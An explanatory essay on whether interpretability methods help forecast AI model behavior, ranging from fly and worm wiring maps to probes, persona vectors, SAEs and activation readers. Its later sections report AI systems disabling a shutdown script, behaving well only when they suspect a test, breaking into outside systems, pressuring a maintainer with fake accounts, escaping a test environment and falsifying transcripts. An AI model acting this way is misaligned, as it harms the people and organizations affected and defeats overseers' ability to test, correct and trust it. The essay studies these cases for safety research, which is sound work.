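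Two results help explain when the forecasts work. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) trained models on three cell lines and tested them on a fourth. Averaging the effects of the same genetic change in the training data gave the highest correlation with the observed changes. A linear model that used text-based descriptions of genes scored 0.515, and the best deep-learning model scored 0.460. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that forecasts from one family of models were reliable when the true response resembled one in the training data, and poor otherwise. Researchers can estimate this resemblance from the forecast before doing the experiment, so they can use the forecasts that are likely to hold and test the rest in the laboratory, even if the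 model can't predict anything very new.

### The wiring of a fly and a worm

Brains provide another test of how much a complete map can predict. In 2024 researchers published a map of every neuron in an adult fruit fly's brain and the connections between them. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simulation of more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The map supplied the number of connections between each pair of neurons, and each neuron's predicted chemical messenger determined whether it would excite or inhibit the neurons it connected to.

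When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly predicted neurons that respond to taste and that flies need to start feeding. They also activated simulated neurons in the feeding region, one type at a time, to predict which would make a fly extend its mouthparts, then tested the predictions by activating the same neurons in live flies with light. The predictions matched the results well. The simulation also identified neurons that flies use to groom their antennae.

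The fly simulation is one of the best examples of a forecast from a static map. It treats all neurons as electrically alike and leaves out slower chemical signals, such as those that depend on hunger. Its success therefore suggests that the wiring largely determines how these short paths from senses to muscles behave. But the forecasts were mostly about which neurons take part, not how strongly a fly would respond. A useful baseline would be a list of the neurons with the most connections from the sugar sensors. If that list predicted nearly as well, the simulation would add little to the wiring map.

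The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues tested how well the diagram predicts the flow of signals. They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded the others, measuring 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to neurons they aren't directly connected to, sometimes affecting them in less than a second. The measured responses predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

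Yet the same kind of diagram had already produced a correct forecast about movement. In 2017 Gang Yan and colleagues used control theory, the mathematics of steering a system through its inputs. In the simplest case, two muscles that take all their signals from one neuron can only move in a fixed proportion, but a second neuron that connects to just one of them allows them to move independently. Yan's team calculated which types of neuron were ones whose loss would reduce the number of muscles the worm can control independently. They found 12, and earlier experiments had implicated 11 of them in movement. The function of the other, PDB, was unknown. When the researchers destroyed it with a laser, the worms could still move, but their deep bends lost much of their normal bias toward one side of the body.

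They also made forecasts about individual neurons within one type, called DD. They correctly predicted that destroying DD04 or DD05 would affect movement and that destroying DD02 or DD03 would not. These successes are too few to give an error rate, but a guess based only on the neurons' type would have been the same for all four.

The two worm results are compatible because they concern different questions. Yan's team was working out whether muscles can move independently, which depends mainly on which connections exist. Randi's team would have needed the strength, sign and timing of a connection to predict the signal from one neuron to another, and the wiring diagram gives these poorly or not at all. A language model's weights include the strength and sign of every connection, so its developers are better placed than someone with a worm's wiring diagram.

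### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

A developer might want to forecast whether a model's answer is correct. The baseline, which takes little compute, is the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the tokens in its answer. The developer could also train a probe (a simple classifier) on the activations from right and wrong answers. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared these with a method that uses knowledge of how the model solves the task.

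One task was to say whether an item's price falls between two limits. Earlier work had found directions in the activations that represent the intermediate steps, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. The researchers take this part of the activations from a new question and copy it into the model while it answers other questions that it is known to get right. If the answers change in the way the intermediate step implies, the model is probably using its usual method on the new question, so they predict that its answer is correct. Otherwise, they predict an error.

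The researchers developed all the methods on ordinary prompts for Llama 3 8B, an open model, and then altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. For the price task, they replaced dollars with lira. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91%, and the researchers used each method to predict which answers were wrong. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. For confidence, the table gives the best of the four versions they tried.

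| Task and change to the prompt | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Known mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Who received the drink, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, longer prompt | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

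The method based on the mechanism did best in 8 of the 10 altered settings. On ordinary price questions, it scored 0.907 and the probe scored 0.955, so a developer who tested only on those questions would have chosen the probe. But changing the currency cut the probe's score to 0.63, apparently because it had learned to recognize something that accompanied errors in the original prompts but not in the new ones.

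Knowing the mechanism helped most on the simple tasks that researchers understood best. The multiple-choice exam mixes subjects such as law and algebra, which share little except their format, so there was no detailed mechanism to check and the advantage over confidence was small. The method also requires running the model many times for each question, whereas measuring confidence requires no extra runs. Researchers have to run the model on a new prompt before they can predict whether its answer is right. The method is therefore a good warning system, but developers can't use it to predict how the model will handle prompts that nobody has written yet.

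### Forecasting a rule from attention patterns

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, attempted that kind of forecast with very small models. They trained 270 networks to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules gave the same answer for every training example. The first rule was that a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The second also required each closing parenthesis to come after its own opening one. The string "())(" satisfies only the first rule, and no string like it appeared in training. All the networks learned the training task almost perfectly, but they classified such strings differently from one another.

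The researchers examined which positions each network's attention heads drew information from in ordinary strings. In some networks, a head distinguished positions where too many parentheses had closed from other positions. These networks usually followed the stricter rule on the new strings. A similar approach worked for 79 networks that learned to turn English statements into questions.

Here too, a simple baseline could have made some correct forecasts from the number of layers alone, because networks with one layer never learned the stricter rule. But the attention patterns also predicted the rule among networks with two layers and among those with three, and Li and colleagues report that these patterns added information beyond the training settings. Ordinary test scores would not have helped, since they were nearly the same for all the networks.

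The most common kind of head predicted the stricter rule. Yet when the researchers removed the attention patterns in networks with such heads by making attention uniform, the networks followed that rule more often, so the heads had been working against it. The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, but it often had large effects on the new strings. A removal experiment on familiar inputs may therefore fail to reveal a part that matters on unfamiliar ones.

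This seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, who found that parts with a causal role gave the most reliable forecasts. But Huang's team predicted individual answers from one model, while Li's team predicted differences between models. Li's attention heads are like genetic markers, which can predict height without affecting it but may no longer predict it in another population. A quarter of the most common kind of head behaved differently on the new strings. The method also needs many trained models to find out which internal signs go with which behavior. Researchers can train 270 tiny networks for this purpose, but nobody trains 270 versions of a leading language model.

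### Forecasting character from training data

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues, working with Anthropic, introduced *persona vectors* to help developers predict how a model will change before they finetune it. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery or making things up. Like other steering vectors, they come from a contrast, here between replies written with and without instructions to show the trait.

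To make a forecast, they take the prompts in a proposed set of training data and compare the replies in the data with those the model would have written itself:

expected shift = average reading on the training replies − average reading on the model's own replies

If the training replies average 3 on the flattery direction and the model's own replies average 1, the expected shift is 2, and training should make the model flatter more. Across many finetuned versions of two open models with 7 and 8 billion weights, a larger expected shift generally went with a larger change in the trait. Some datasets contained only mistakes, such as wrong solutions to math problems, but training on them could still make a model more malicious. Emergent misalignment had shown that this sort of side effect is hard to foresee.

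The baseline is to have another language model read the data and flag bad examples. Screening with persona vectors caught some examples that this check missed. Replies that answered vague questions as if they were clear, for example, tended to make the model invent more facts, although they didn't look obviously wrong. Access to activations therefore offers an advantage before anyone spends money on training. But the vectors forecast which datasets will cause larger shifts, not exactly how often the finetuned model will flatter a given group of users. Developers also have to name a trait before they can look for it, so they would miss a change that nobody thought of.

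### A contest on mathematical reasoning

The tests on model internals so far used small models or simple tasks. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, a contest built on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, in which AI systems solve very difficult competition problems. Contestants receive a problem, a model that solved it and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still succeed after the change. In one geometry problem, for example, the organizers can change a triangle's side lengths and calculate the new answer automatically. If the model gets most of the altered versions wrong, its original success counts as fragile.

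Before the contest opened, the organizers tried two simple methods on a sample of problems, using one open model with 8 billion weights. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe that read the model's activations at the end of the problem, before the model began its solution, was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while it worked through the solution was right 69%.

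The confidence method therefore did better than the probe, but this is weak evidence about the value of examining a model's internals. The margins of error were 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so the probe may be no better than guessing, and the gap between the two methods could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven, because the confidence method uses the whole solution, which may run to thousands of tokens, while the probe uses a single moment before the solution begins. Neither method uses knowledge of how the model solves the problem, which is what helped Huang and colleagues most. The organizers had no such knowledge to start from for olympiad geometry.

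The contest was designed to be a better test. Its hidden set combines 30 unpublished problems with at least eight models, for about 240 cases, and contestants may use any combination of weights, activations and token probabilities. If the cases were independent, a method that is right 65% of the time would have a standard error of about 3 points. The real uncertainty is larger because every model gets the same 30 problems. The organizers planned to release the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026, and the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists a workshop on the results for 11 December. The winning entry would show that access to internals is worth the effort only if it beat the confidence baseline on these new problems by more than a few points.

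## Use of internal evidence on released models

Most of the forecast tests so far used small or open models. The companies that build the leading models have complete access to them before anyone else does, and they have good reason to use it, since a model that misbehaves after release can harm the public and the company. Their researchers may want to explain something a model has already done (diagnosis), notice a problem as it happens (monitoring) or work out what a model will do in new situations (forecasting). A method can be good at one of these and poor at another. For example, a person's DNA may help to explain a heart attack even if nobody could have used that DNA to predict it.

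### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To test whether this work was useful, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues applied SAEs to the monitoring task of detecting prompts from users who want help causing harm. They published the results in March 2025.

The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights as it processed 4,046 prompts. The test set contained 3,850 prompts of kinds not used in training. Some hid a harmful request inside a jailbreak that was absent from the training data. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to repeat a nasty sentence in capital letters.

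The team expected SAEs to do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. A probe can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, and a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. But the probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAEs' imperfect copies of the activations also did worse, so those copies were part of the problem.

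The SAEs were useful for checking the data. Only the harmless set of prompts contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was one of the best at separating the two sets. The researchers removed this difference and others like it, which probably helped the probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods without SAEs could detect such flaws about as well.

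Sam Marks of Anthropic disputed what the experiment had tested. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not have beaten the probe, because a classifier built from a few clear concepts doesn't necessarily generalize better than one built from many. He thought the result should lower people's expectations of interpretability in general, at least for tasks where an ordinary classifier works well. He expects interpretability to help more when nobody can collect the right training examples. For instance, it may be hard to find examples that show whether a model is giving the answer it thinks is correct or the one its user thinks is correct.

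### DeepMind's change of course

The DeepMind team cut back its research on SAEs and later gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the team's alternative, "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task on today's models that resembles it, and try the simplest methods first.

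The team had been disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. SAEs' copying errors showed no sign of going away, and self-repair made removal experiments hard to interpret. Models had also begun to write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single result could depend on thousands of randomly chosen tokens and on the tools' output. But the models had also become more interesting to study directly, because they now did things like cheat on tasks and recognize when they were being tested.

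The team also regretted how it had measured progress in the first half of 2024, when it mostly tried to make SAEs reproduce activations more accurately with fewer features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* gives a good reason to distrust that measure. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of SAE found only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. A polygenic score can likewise account for much of the variation in height without identifying the causal variants.

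In one of its own investigations, the team diagnosed a model's behavior and correctly predicted how to change it by reading and editing text, without needing access to the model's internals. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down came first, the model complied every time.

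Some researchers still want to understand networks completely. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* points to circuits that are becoming simpler and more faithful to the original model, and argues that knowing a mechanism makes it much easier to tell what is really happening. DeepMind's team doesn't rule this out but wants to judge such work by its results on practical tasks. One company's change of priorities is significant evidence about near-term prospects, because these researchers had complete access to large models and had spent years on the more ambitious approach, but it can't show that full reverse-engineering is impossible.

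### How Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved when it suspected a test

DeepMind's main example of the pragmatic approach came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests, which include fictional scenarios like the blackmail scenario. The rate of misconduct had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. Anthropic could therefore no longer use the tests to tell how the model would behave with real users.

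A team led by Jack Lindsey used steering to try to remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. The researchers recorded the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, which Nanda describes in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as being like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". They then reran the scenarios while subtracting a multiple of the difference between the two sets of activations. This partly suppressed the suspicion, and the rate of misconduct rose to about 8%.

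The best vector came from a single pair of prompts. The researchers also tried SAEs, which did no better. Nanda concluded that the field's ambitious attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing to this result, and that subtracting one difference had worked. But the researchers had to read and change the model's activations, so the case supports having access, though not the search for a complete map. Prompting beat steering in AxBench, but it is a poor substitute here. A test could also include a prompt saying that the situation is real, so such a prompt is weak evidence to a model that suspects it is being tested.

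The 8% is harder to interpret than the 0%. It may understate how often the model misbehaves when it has no suspicion, because some suspicion may have remained. It could also be too high if the vector had a side effect, such as weakening the model's ethical reasoning. One way to check for a side effect is to add random vectors of the same size and see whether misconduct rises as much. Several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead to blackmail. Either those vectors kept the model from voicing its suspicion without removing it, or the successful vector did something more than remove suspicion.

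The case is strong as a diagnosis because it showed that a perfect test result was misleading, but it is untested as a forecast. Testing it would require comparing the 8% with how often the released model misbehaved in similar real situations, which may be rare or hard to recognize.

### Reading what a model doesn't write down

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalize.

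One reason for the change is that developers may be losing their easiest way to monitor models. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or another model can check this text for signs of trouble. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, a monitor that reads only text will miss more and more of a model's reasoning.

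Researchers can use Anthropic's *Jacobian lens* to read some of what a model computes but does not write. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each of a model's later numbers would change for a small change in each earlier number. These values vary with the text, so researchers average them over many token positions. This gives them one fixed table for each layer, which they use to translate that layer's activations into words.

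Suppose raising one activation by 1 would raise the score for the word "Texas" by 0.6 at one position and by 0.4 at another. The average slope is 0.5, so an activation of 4 on a new prompt adds 2 to the lens's reading for "Texas". A high total reading on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas would suggest that the model is using Texas as a step in its reasoning, even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

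A few positions with extreme slopes can badly distort the average. A third position with a slope of 20 would raise the average to 7, and the reading from 2 to 28. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens that reduces this problem. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each cluster and combines the tables with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Because it still relies on averages, it shows what an activation tends to do, which may not be what it did on a particular prompt.

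Another Anthropic method describes a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognized a test without saying so, and the researchers supported the finding with other methods. These additional checks matter because the training rewards accurate rebuilding, and a description could contain a plausible mistake and still earn a high reward.

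Anthropic does not yet consider activation-reading methods reliable enough to be its main defense, though they can catch problems that a text monitor misses. This is well short of the goal Amodei set in 2025 of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

### Investigating real incidents

Anthropic's interpretability researchers also help investigate cases in which its models have caused or nearly caused real damage. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly and the connection was live.

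To look for more cases, the company searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A detector with a false alarm rate of just 0.1% would wrongly flag about 481,000 transcripts in a collection this size, along with the four serious incidents. Even a probe as good as DeepMind's would therefore need a second, more careful check of the transcripts it flagged.

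Another incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

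Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both tendencies in documents published with earlier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). So the company knew about the tendencies in advance but did not foresee these actions. Similarly, a geneticist may know that a patient has a high risk of heart disease but can't tell from a genetic risk score whether or when the patient will have a heart attack.

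XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The same question arose with Sonnet 4.5, and steering might help here too. If the newer models still behaved well after researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, the case for better training would be stronger.

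Access to a model's internals helps only if investigators can use it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, investigated using about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability.

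Anyone with a model's weights and the exact text of a run can recompute the activations later. In this case the investigators lacked the weights, and some of the text was false. But simpler monitoring might have been enough. OpenAI says its current system for reading models' written reasoning, if it had been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Case reports like these can show that a method worked at least once on a full-sized model, which experiments on toy networks can't. They usually don't reveal how often it fails. Suppose a company examines 100 puzzling transcripts, explains 10 of them and publishes the best three. Readers would see the same three reports if it had explained 90. Unusually, Lindsey and colleagues gave a rough success rate for their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Companies also have a commercial interest in making their models look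 good, and outsiders rarely have the weights needed to repeat the work. A parallel investigation like AISI's is a useful check, particularly when it reaches a different conclusion.

### Forecasting the effects of training

Anthropic would also like to use interpretability to predict how training will shape a model's behavior. Lindsey writes that alignment training currently "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had encountered the same problem when they trained a model on artificial temptations. Persona vectors only partly predict the effects of training, so a developer who wants to know how broadly a new behavior will generalize still has to train the model and test it in many situations.

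In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Fazl Barez and colleagues give a cautious answer to whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They find interpretability useful for monitoring, steering and editing models, but see it as one method to combine with others, including behavioral tests. They think it is still unclear whether current techniques can deal with failures that behavioral tests handle badly, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. They also warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can give developers false confidence. For example, if Anthropic had found no sign of suspicion inside Sonnet 4.5, it might have trusted the 0% result.
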